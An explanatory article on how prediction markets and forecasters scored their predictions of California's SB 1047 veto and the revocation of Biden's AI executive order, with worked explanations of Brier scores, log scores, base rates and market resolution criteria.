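# How forecasters and prediction markets anticipated the AI governance reversals of 2024 and 2025

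## The three reversals and how a forecast is scored

In late 2023, governments began to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with safety as the stated aim. Between September 2024 and February 2025, three events moved policy away from that aim. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the risks of very large AI models. On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A summit in Paris, the third in a series that had begun with safety, focused mostly on investment and adoption.

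Forecasters had put probabilities on some of these events beforehand, and analysts had made predictions in words. Judging those predictions requires knowing exactly what happened and on which day, because small differences in wording can change whether a forecast was right. It also requires a way to score a stated probability against the outcome.

### SB 1047

AGORA, a database of AI legislation, dates State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to 7 February 2024 in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered few models. Until 2027, it applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and to versions of those models that were trained further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

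Before training a model of that size, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. The penalty for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training,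 and 30% for a repeat violation.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day. It reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records, and he vetoed it on 29 September. During those twenty days, forecasters had a finished text and only one person's decision to predict, which made the problem unusually well defined for political forecasting.

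Newsom's stated objections were to the bill's design rather than to AI regulation in general. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that a California-only law might be warranted. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that he also announced that day that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. The veto therefore settled the prediction "Newsom will veto this bill" but not the broader prediction "Newsom will block AI safety law in California".

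### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs the federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. This one, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles and gave agencies many tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, had 270 days to help produce guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws.

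Section 4.2 was the part that bound companies. It drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Developers had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other limits, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that SB 1047 later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. SB 1047 would have gone beyond reporting by imposing a duty of care and allowing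 lawsuits.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda and lists the AI order as item (ggg). Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January and ordered a review of what agencies had done under the revoked order. It is easy to mistake for the repeal because its opening describes it as revoking certain AI policies, but its fifth section already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

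The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, judged that the repeal of Biden's AI executive order itself had little substantive impact because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. MacKenzie, in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed that most of the projects were complete but noted that the repeal immediately ended frontier developers' continuing duty to share safety test results with the government.

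### From Bletchley to Paris

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, days after Biden signed the order. It focused on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed it.

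The Seoul summit followed on 21–22 May 2024 with a wider agenda. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The most concrete results were still on safety. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and leading developers that had not yet published a framework for measuring their models' risks were to do so before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

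That next summit was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists its five themes as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Bletchley had capped attendance at 100. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a marked shift from safety to "action", meaning adoption, and reports that France secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

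"Reversal" fits Paris less well than it fits the other two events. The veto and the revocation were single, dated acts, whereas Paris was a change of emphasis that had partly begun in Seoul, so forecasts about it are much harder to score.

### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to collect 40 cents on average, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells. The price settles when neither side sees enough profit to keep trading, and observers read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

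The reading is rough because fees, or the prospect of tying up money for months, can stop traders from correcting a price that is a few cents off. In a market with few traders or little money, the price may reflect a single person's opinion. *Prediction Market FAQ*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advises readers to trust a prediction market over all the experts when they cannot tell which expert to believe. That advice assumes informed traders with enough at stake to fix mistakes, which a small market on a state bill might have lacked.

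The four platforms covered here work differently. Kalshi and Polymarket take real money, in dollars or in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinRithm. Manifold users trade in a play-money currency called mana. Anyone can open a question there, and that person normally decides how it resolves. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says that Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a prediction market. Its users enter probabilities and earn scores, and the site combines the entries into a "community prediction", which Metaculus describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A confident trader with a lot of money can move the price on Polymarket a long way, but on Metaculus that person's forecast would be one entry among many, since the median doesn't depend on how much anyone would stake.

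All four need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No. These can matter more than the headline question. "Will Newsom sign SB 1047?" and "Will SB 1047 become law?" can resolve differently, because a California bill becomes law without a signature if the governor lets the deadline pass. A question on whether Trump would issue a new AI order on his first day in office would have resolved No, but the same question with a one-week limit would have resolved Yes. Sources can also disagree on a simple count. CSIS gives 61 signatories for the Paris statement, while the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60. "Will Paris turn away from safety?" can't be resolved until someone writes down a test for it.

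### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For a set of forecasts, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

where N is the number of events, f_t is the probability given to event t, and o_t is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some writers add up the error on both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

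The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln(p)$$

Higher scores are better here. A forecaster who gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0, and everyone else scores below zero. Because people find permanently negative scores confusing, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rescaled version called the Baseline score. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the right outcome, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns +100.

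In an invented example, a city council passes a parking ordinance, and three forecasters put the chance that the mayor signs it at 50%, 80% and 95%.

| Forecast | Does the mayor sign? | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 50% | No | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| 80% | No | 0.64 | −1.61 | −132 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | −0.05 | +93 |
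| 95% | No | 0.9025 | −3.00 | −332 |

Raising a forecast from 80% to 95% improves the Brier score by about 0.04 if the mayor signs and worsens it by about 0.26 if not, seven times as much. Under the log score, the loss is about eight times the gain. A forecaster can therefore expect a better score from 95% than from 80% only if they believe the chance of signing is above roughly 88%.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who honestly answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who claims 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

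The Brier and log rules treat near-certain forecasts differently. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a wrong forecast of 99.9% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a wrong forecast of 100% has a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so no forecast can score minus infinity.

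Comparing forecasts from different dates reveals little about skill, because a market price from the morning of a veto will usually be more accurate than one from a month earlier. Metaculus accounts for timing by averaging each forecaster's score over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the remaining days count as zero, so a forecaster who was nearly certain of a first-day revocation on a year-long question would have received a small score for an excellent forecast.

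### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A single event cannot test this, because either outcome is compatible with a 70% forecast. If the mayor refuses to sign, the forecaster who gave an 80% chance of signing gets a bad score but has not demonstrably made a mistake, since events given an 80% chance should fail to happen about one time in five. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

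Three events are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill. If three independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, all three will happen about 51% of the time. At 95% each the figure is 86%, and at 50% each it is 12.5%. Seeing all three happen is therefore some evidence against a forecast of 50% each, but it barely distinguishes a forecast of 80% from one of 95%. The events of 2024 and 2025 also weren't independent, since the 2024 election put into office the administration that revoked the order and then sent its vice president to Paris. Worse, the three are grouped together only because they all went the same way, so anyone who habitually bet against AI safety rules would score very well on them. A fair test would include cases where the rules survived.

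Besides being well calibrated, a skilled forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a state's governors veto 15% of the bills they receive, a forecaster who answers 15% every time will be well calibrated but will never identify which bills are more likely to be vetoed. The Brier and log scores reward both skills.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast in this sense gives an event, a deadline and a probability, so it can be scored against what happens. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, usually without a probability. Without one, the formulas above can't score it, and if events go another way, the author can fairly reply that the scenario was only one possibility among many.

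Detail makes the problem worse. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full, so a scenario that detailed will usually fail as a whole even when each step was likely. People disagree about whether scenarios should be scored at all, but many contain statements specific enough to check individually, such as that a law passes by a certain year or that a government takes control of a laboratory. Without a stated probability, such a statement has no Brier score, and a reader who supplies a probability afterwards is partly scoring their own guess.

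## Markets and traders on Newsom's SB 1047 decision

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to act on SB 1047. Twelve days before his veto, traders on Polymarket still gave the bill a 46% chance of becoming law. They cut that to 20% in one day, after Newsom expressed doubts about the bill at a conference. People who had followed the bill closely then argued about how well the traders had done.

### From the bill's introduction to the governor's desk

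Betting began in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced the bill. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz told his newsletter readers that he had created a market on Manifold, a play-money site, on whether the bill would become law. He spent most of the post going through the text clause by clause and gave no probability of his own. The market stayed open until the veto.

At that stage, a price had to reflect the chance that the legislature would pass the bill and Newsom would accept it. If traders had given the bill a 60% chance of passing and, if it passed, a 60% chance of Newsom accepting it, the right price would have been 36%, even though they thought each step was more likely than not. A low price in the spring would therefore be weak evidence of what traders expected Newsom to do.

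Doubt about whether the legislature would pass SB 1047 shrank over the summer. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to Bustamante's legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 15 August Wiener amended it substantially after advice from industry, dropping the penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9.

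By August, some observers no longer saw the legislature as the main obstacle. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #78* that the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it and would fail if he didn't, because California's legislature never overrides a veto. Mowshowitz added that a bill would probably not reach the governor's desk if he had announced in advance that he would veto it. Newsom had made no such announcement. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported that he equivocated when reporters asked about the bill in May, saying that lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it. Traders could therefore infer from the bill's arrival on his desk only that he had kept his options open.

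### What each market asked

The bill would also have become law if Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* reminded clients while he was still deciding. Question writers treated that case differently, so the forecast prices are comparable only after adjusting for it.

Mowshowitz's Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, would have resolved Yes if any substantively similar bill became law, with or without a signature, though he reserved the right to resolve it No if lawmakers gutted the bill. The Metaculus question, whose wording appears on Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, was narrower because it required the legislature to pass the bill and the governor to sign it before 1 October. If Newsom had neither signed nor vetoed SB 1047 by the deadline,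 it would have become law, but the Metaculus question would have resolved No.

In Polymarket's version, traders bet on whether the bill would become law by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 30 September. This was arguably narrower than whether it would become law at all, because a bill that becomes law when a deadline expires arguably does so at midnight, one minute too late. After a veto, the market would stay open until the end of the month in case the legislature overrode it, which was also unlikely. An override takes two thirds of each house, which in the Assembly means 54 votes, six more than SB 1047 had received.

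A fourth question had narrower terms than its title suggests. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024) would resolve Yes only if the law contained a "kill switch" that reached copies of a model outside the developer's control. Commenters pointed out that the bill contained no such requirement, and in late August the question's creator confirmed that a law without one would count as No. One trader had an open order to bet No at 5%, but that price was not an estimate of SB 1047's chance of becoming law.

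| Question | What counted as Yes | If Newsom had done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Law by 11:59 pm on 30 September | Unclear |
| Manifold, long-running market | Law this session, in similar form | Yes |
| Metaculus | Passed, and signed before 1 October | No |
| Manifold, "kill switch" market | Law before 1 October, with a far-reaching shutdown rule | No, on the final text |

Another market, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, had separate contracts for Newsom signing the bill, vetoing it, and letting it become law without his signature. In a copy of the page saved on 20 September, they stood at 17%, 77% and 6%. These prices implied a 23% chance that the bill would become law, and about a quarter of that chance came from the possibility that he would not act. A question that required a signature should therefore have been trading at about 17%.

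The same saved page lists Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus question, which required a signature, at 23%. That matches the chance of the bill becoming law by any route and is six points above the price of "sign" on the three-way market. Perhaps traders on the mirror had missed the signature requirement, or perhaps the gap was ordinary noise in a market that had attracted only 28 traders by the time it closed. At those prices, someone could have bought No on the mirror for 77 mana and "sign" on the three-way market for 17, spending 94 to collect 100 whatever Newsom did. Nobody had taken that profit, which would have been small because each purchase moves the price in a market that size.

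The 23% is a price set by Manifold users betting on how Metaculus would resolve its question, not a Metaculus forecast. Metaculus resolved that question, *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, as No, but scoring the Metaculus community's forecast would require the community's own probability.

Polymarket had the most money at stake. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trading records, lists 519 traders, 3,360 transactions and a volume of $554,000, or about $165 a transaction. Some of that trading took place when the outcome was no longer in doubt. The latest 25 trades on Struct total roughly $8,000, and all of them valued No at 99.8 or 99.9 cents. The total volume was respectable for a market on a state bill, but a single trader with a few thousand dollars could probably still have moved the price on a quiet day.

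### What changed on 17 September

Newsom had received plenty of public advice by the time the bill reached him. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 6 September, a business coalition told him that SB 1047 had "missed the mark entirely" and would impose "untenable liability risks". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill, and KQED reported that several other California Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto. KQED also noted Newsom's warm treatment of the industry, including an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia the month before. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, with reservations, the AI company Anthropic supported the bill. Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, wrote on 9 September that the bill faced "an uncertain future", which was consistent with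 Polymarket's 46%.

On 17 September, Newsom appeared on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he worried that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical". He also warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness.

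Newsom did not fully commit himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him telling the same audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" about the more extreme concerns. But TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) judged that his preference for bills that solve present-day problems did not bode well for SB 1047. It also reported that this was the first time he had explained his thinking on the bill. Until then, traders had been guessing at his attitude from his friends, donors and ambitions.

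Mowshowitz, in a post written after the veto, gives the effect on Polymarket: the price of Yes fell from 46% to 20% that day. The size of the drop shows how much weight traders put on the remarks. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, takes a simple form when the probabilities are written as odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

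Before Newsom's speech, traders put the odds of the bill failing at 54 to 46, or about 1.17. Afterwards they put them at 80 to 20, or 4. Dividing 4 by 1.17 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, meaning traders acted as though Newsom was about 3.4 times as likely to talk this way if he was going to veto the bill as if he was going to sign it.

That figure seems defensible, if cautious. Newsom's remarks suggested a veto, because a governor who plans to sign a bill seldom gives its opponents such a useful quotation two weeks beforehand. But they weren't proof, since he might have planned to sign and still wanted to reassure an audience of software executives.

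Professional observers changed their assessments less than the traders did. The day after the speech, Emerald Expert Briefings' *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) reported Newsom as saying he had not yet decided. Gibson Dunn's lawyers wrote that he had "signaled some discomfort", but as of 24 September they still described his decision as unclear. Neither publication gave a probability, so they can't be scored, but a client who read "unclear" as an even chance would have had a less accurate forecast than Polymarket's.

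Because Newsom vetoed the bill, each forecast's Brier score is the square of the probability it gave to the bill becoming law. Polymarket's score was 0.46² = 0.21 before the speech and 0.20² = 0.04 after it. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, so the market's price before 17 September was only 0.04 better.

| Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket before the speech | 46% | 0.21 |
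| Polymarket after the speech | 20% | 0.04 |
| Manifold's three-way market, copy of 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |
| Manifold's long-running market, same copy | 26% | 0.07 |

Play-money and real-money traders ended up within a few percentage points of each other. Manifold's separate question on whether Newsom would veto the bill stood at 75% in the same copy, almost exactly the 74% implied by the 26% on its long-running market.

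### The 15% base rate

While the markets were still close to even, a participant in an online discussion asked the holders of the largest No positions on Manifold why a veto should be about as likely as not, when California governors veto only about 15% of the bills that reach them. The questioner allowed that the rate might be higher for controversial bills, but said SB 1047 didn't seem to have been very controversial among state politicians. Newsom's national ambitions might make him more attentive to technology companies and the Democratic establishment, but the polls favoured the bill, he might not want to look soft on the big companies, and he might actually care about the subject.

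The 15% veto rate was a fair summary of Newsom's record, since his yearly rate had ranged from about 8% in 2021 to nearly 17% in 2019. A forecaster who applied it directly, giving SB 1047 an 85% chance of becoming law, would have received a Brier score of 0.72.

One of the large holders replied that a veto was about 80% likely and that 50% seemed far too low. The trader argued that Newsom would not want to anger the big technology companies or Pelosi, and had little to gain by signing. The trader set the base rate aside because the controversy was so unusual, citing Pelosi's denunciation of a state bill as the main sign. Another participant believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat.

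If Pelosi and the technology companies had so much influence, it was unclear why the legislature had passed the bill by such wide margins. The trader argued that few people pay attention to how an individual legislator votes, whereas a governor decides alone, and Newsom wanted to be president. Legislators may also have resented a member of Congress interfering in state business. A sceptic replied that Newsom had some reason to discount Pelosi, since she would be 88 by the next presidential election.

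A second large holder accepted most of this reasoning but settled on about 60%. He disputed that the bill had been uncontroversial. Seven Democrats had voted No and many more had not voted, which he took to be a polite No. He guessed that few bills on Newsom's desk had drawn as much opposition from the governor's own party, but admitted he hadn't checked. The Assembly vote of 48 to 16 gives him some support, since 16 of the 80 seats had no recorded vote.

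The trader at 80% had a Brier score of 0.04 and the trader at 60% had a score of 0.16, both better than Polymarket at 46%. Neither trader had private information, and everything they cited was in the newspapers. They agreed on nearly all of it, but their forecasts still differed by twenty percentage points.

### An emotional hedge

The trader who guessed 60% said his position on Manifold was largely an "emotional hedge", and that without that motive he would have bet the same way but in much smaller amounts.

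An emotional hedge works like insurance. A person who badly wants a bill to become law buys contracts that pay if it fails, so the winnings would offset some of their disappointment. If the bill passes, they lose some money but are happy with the result.

Hedging can push the market price away from traders' actual beliefs. Someone who thinks a veto is 60% likely and cares only about profit will buy No contracts only while they cost less than 60 cents. A hedger may keep buying at 65 or 70 cents, because the payout is worth more to them if they are disappointed by a veto. With enough hedgers, the price of a veto rises above the probability that anyone assigns to it. Other traders can correct the price by selling, and partisans who bet on the outcome they want push it the other way, but in a thin market a few large hedgers could leave it several points off. Here the error would have made Manifold's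 traders look more accurate than they were, since hedging would have raised the price of a veto and Newsom did veto the bill.

### Which bills to compare it with

The dispute over the base rate was about the comparison class, or which past cases to treat as similar. All bills that reach the governor form a large, clearly defined class, but most are routine, and few attract a campaign by some of the world's richest companies.

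Another market provides a small test of forecasting from the broad class. In September 2024, Newsom was also considering SB 961, another Wiener bill, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?*, a trader reasoned that the bill would more likely than not become law because it had passed the legislature and Newsom vetoes about 15% of bills. Newsom vetoed it too. A powerful industry opposed both bills, though two cases prove very little.

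AI bills seem a more natural reference class, but here they would have led a forecaster further astray. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* counts 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed that season, on subjects including deepfakes and watermarks. TechCrunch had reported 38 AI bills on his desk on 17 September, but the two figures don't establish that he rejected more than half, because they probably used different definitions and some of the 17 may have left his desk before TechCrunch's count. The signed bills had narrow targets, a distinction Newsom himself drew in his veto message when he described them as "regulating specific, known risks posed by AI".

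The reference class closest to the large holders' reasoning was technology bills that big companies opposed, and Newsom's record on those was mixed. In 2023 he vetoed a bill requiring human drivers aboard self-driving trucks, but on 20 September 2024 he signed limits on addictive social media feeds for children over the industry's objections. Lorena Gonzalez, who represents California's labour unions, told the Los Angeles Times that "innovation" was his favourite word. That record supports a veto rate well above 15%, perhaps near 50%, but 80% is hard to justify without relying on Pelosi's opposition and Newsom's possible presidential ambitions. Those two considerations may have been sound, but they were specific to this bill, so traders could not look up a base rate for them.

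The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence for a veto had to be. For a forecaster who starts from all bills, the chance of a veto is 15%, or odds of about 0.18. Moving from there to 54%, the chance Polymarket traders gave to failure before the speech, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 7, and moving to 80% requires a ratio of about 23. That is a lot to expect from newspaper stories about a governor's friends and ambitions. Starting from an even chance, the trader at 80% needed a ratio of only 4. The choice of comparison class therefore affected the final number more than anything the participants said about Pelosi.

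Although the veto makes the narrow class look better in hindsight, it alone can't show that the questioner was wrong, because an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. A better argument against the 15% is that this bill had opponents most bills lack, which anyone could see beforehand.

### Whether Newsom vetoed it for the reasons traders gave

The traders who expected a veto may have been right for the wrong reasons. They cited Pelosi, Newsom's ambitions and pressure from technology companies, none of which Newsom mentioned in his veto message. His stated complaint was that the bill ignored small models that might be just as dangerous, which seemed inconsistent with his worry twelve days earlier about a chilling effect on the industry.

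Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, didn't believe the veto message. He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a stricter bill, and offered three other possible explanations: concern for the industry, successful lobbying, or a calculation about the presidency. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which draws on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, points to the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill. In 2021 Conway had helped organise the technology industry against an attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the cause.

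These are the losing side's explanations. They fit what traders had said in advance, but there is no direct evidence of what decided the matter. A commenter on Manifold's long-running market thought the announcement was an attempt to please both camps, giving opponents a veto and supporters strong words about risk. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, thought Newsom meant at least some of what he said, and Newsom did sign a frontier AI safety law a year later, according to Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). Traders only had to predict whether Newsom would sign or veto SB 1047, so they could profit without knowing his reasons.

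### Ball, Mowshowitz and the free money

Ball was the harshest critic of the markets. Lawfare's podcast about the veto introduced him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball wrote that the veto had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" and that the prediction markets had been "low-iq throughout", perhaps because there was too little trading. Mowshowitz took him to mean that the veto was obvious after the chilling-effect remarks.

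He replied that Polymarket and Manifold had both been open for trading, and their traders plainly did not regard the result as certain. If it had been obvious, he argued, someone would have taken the "Free Money" by betting on it.

After the speech, a No contract on Polymarket cost about 80 cents and would pay a dollar within two weeks if the bill failed, a return of 25%. A trader who was 95% sure of a veto would have expected to make about 19%, and Struct lists no fees on the market. A few people with that much confidence and modest savings should have been enough to push the price of No to 90 cents or more.

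Ball's suggestion that there was too little trading could be true, and it would answer part of Mowshowitz's question. Polymarket had barred US residents since a 2022 settlement with American regulators, which officially excluded most of the people who follow Sacramento politics for a living. Anyone buying in quantity would also have driven up the price they paid. Manifold admitted Americans, but they traded mainly in play money. It had only just begun testing "sweepstakes" versions of some markets, including this one, with cash prizes.

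This doesn't show that the veto was obvious. To move from Polymarket's price before the speech to 95% confidence in a veto, a trader would have had to think Newsom was about 16 times as likely to make those remarks if he planned to veto the bill as if he planned to sign it. Lawyers paid to follow the bill were still calling the decision unclear a week later. Ball commented after the veto, when nobody could bet against him. The trader who put the chance of a veto at 80% while the price was near even has a better claim than Ball to have predicted it.

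Ball's argument is stronger for the weeks before the speech. A price of 46% scored hardly better than a 50% guess, and the evidence that persuaded the large holders was public. But the trader at 60% had the same evidence and was less than ten points from Polymarket. After the speech, a forecast of 95% would have improved on the market's Brier score by less than 0.04. It would take many more bills to show whether a gap that small separates a good forecast from a stupid one.

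### The share-price test

Mowshowitz also used the stock market to assess whether SB 1047 would have harmed the AI industry. If investors thought it would, shares in companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. If the shares didn't move, he argued, opponents had exaggerated their warnings.

Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported the veto for Fortune at 6:26 pm Eastern time on a Sunday. The stock exchanges were closed, so no one could watch share prices respond minute by minute. Ball suspected Newsom of picking the hour of a San Francisco 49ers football game so that few people would notice. A trader on Manifold wondered that evening whether Nvidia would get a boost in the morning. Nvidia got no major boost, and Mowshowitz saw no major move in the other shares either.

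Opponents of the bill could answer that investors had already priced in the veto. Mowshowitz therefore checked the shares on 17 September, when Polymarket's price fell by 26 points during a trading day. He found no substantial movement then either, and concluded that the reaction, especially Nvidia's, was "incompatible" with the bill having a substantial impact on the AI industry as a whole. He conceded that Google and Microsoft might conceivably have gained or lost from rules that applied only to a few large firms, but argued that a serious slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia because it sells the chips.

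The argument is clever, and it can detect only large effects. If the bill becoming law would cut a company's value by a fraction L, then a fall in the chance of that should raise the share price by roughly

$$\text{rise} \approx (p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}) \times L$$

If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 10%, the fall in the bill's chance of becoming law from 46% to 20% should have added 2.6% to the share price on 17 September. The veto should have added another 2% on 30 September. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by only 1%, the gains would have been about 0.3% and 0.2%. Nvidia's shares often moved by 2% or 3% in a day in 2024 for unrelated reasons, so these smaller effects would have been undetectable. Even the larger ones would have been hard to identify by looking at a chart, which is the method Mowshowitz used. A proper test would at least subtract the overall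 market's movement.

Other news could also have masked a small gain from the veto. Mowshowitz mentions Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies very pure quartz for making semiconductors. Investors were worried that same Monday about possible damage to that supply. They may also have noticed that Newsom's veto message promised further AI legislation, which could impose a different burden.

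Much of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned companies without a share price, such as start-ups and developers who release their models openly. Harm to them might not affect Nvidia's shares for years, if ever. The test therefore helps assess the claim that the bill would cripple the AI industry, but it provides little evidence on whether the bill would hurt small developers.

The calculation also assumes that stock investors gave the same odds as Polymarket's traders. If investors had thought all along that Newsom was 90% likely to veto the bill, the whole episode could have raised share prices by no more than a tenth of L, and flat prices would be unsurprising even if the law were harmful. Ball's complaint about the markets therefore applies to this test too, because share prices can show less about the bill the more obvious the veto was in advance.

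## Markets and platforms on revocation of the 2023 executive order

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order more than thirteen months before he did it. "When I'm re-elected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he said, in a pledge quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer. In the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, and said he would do both on "day one". Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?*, a page that collects predictions, dates his pledge to 2 December 2023 and the Republican Party's to 8 July 2024. The party's platform called the order dangerous and promised to repeal it, but did not say when.

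Forecasters in 2024 could therefore look up what Trump intended, but they had to judge whether he would win the election and, if so, whether he would keep his word.

### The Metaculus question

On 19 January 2024, seven weeks after the pledge, Metaculus opened *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a question on whether the government would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. About thirty people made forecasts. The last community forecast was 88.5%, with a range of 82% to 95%, and the question resolved Yes on 20 January 2025.

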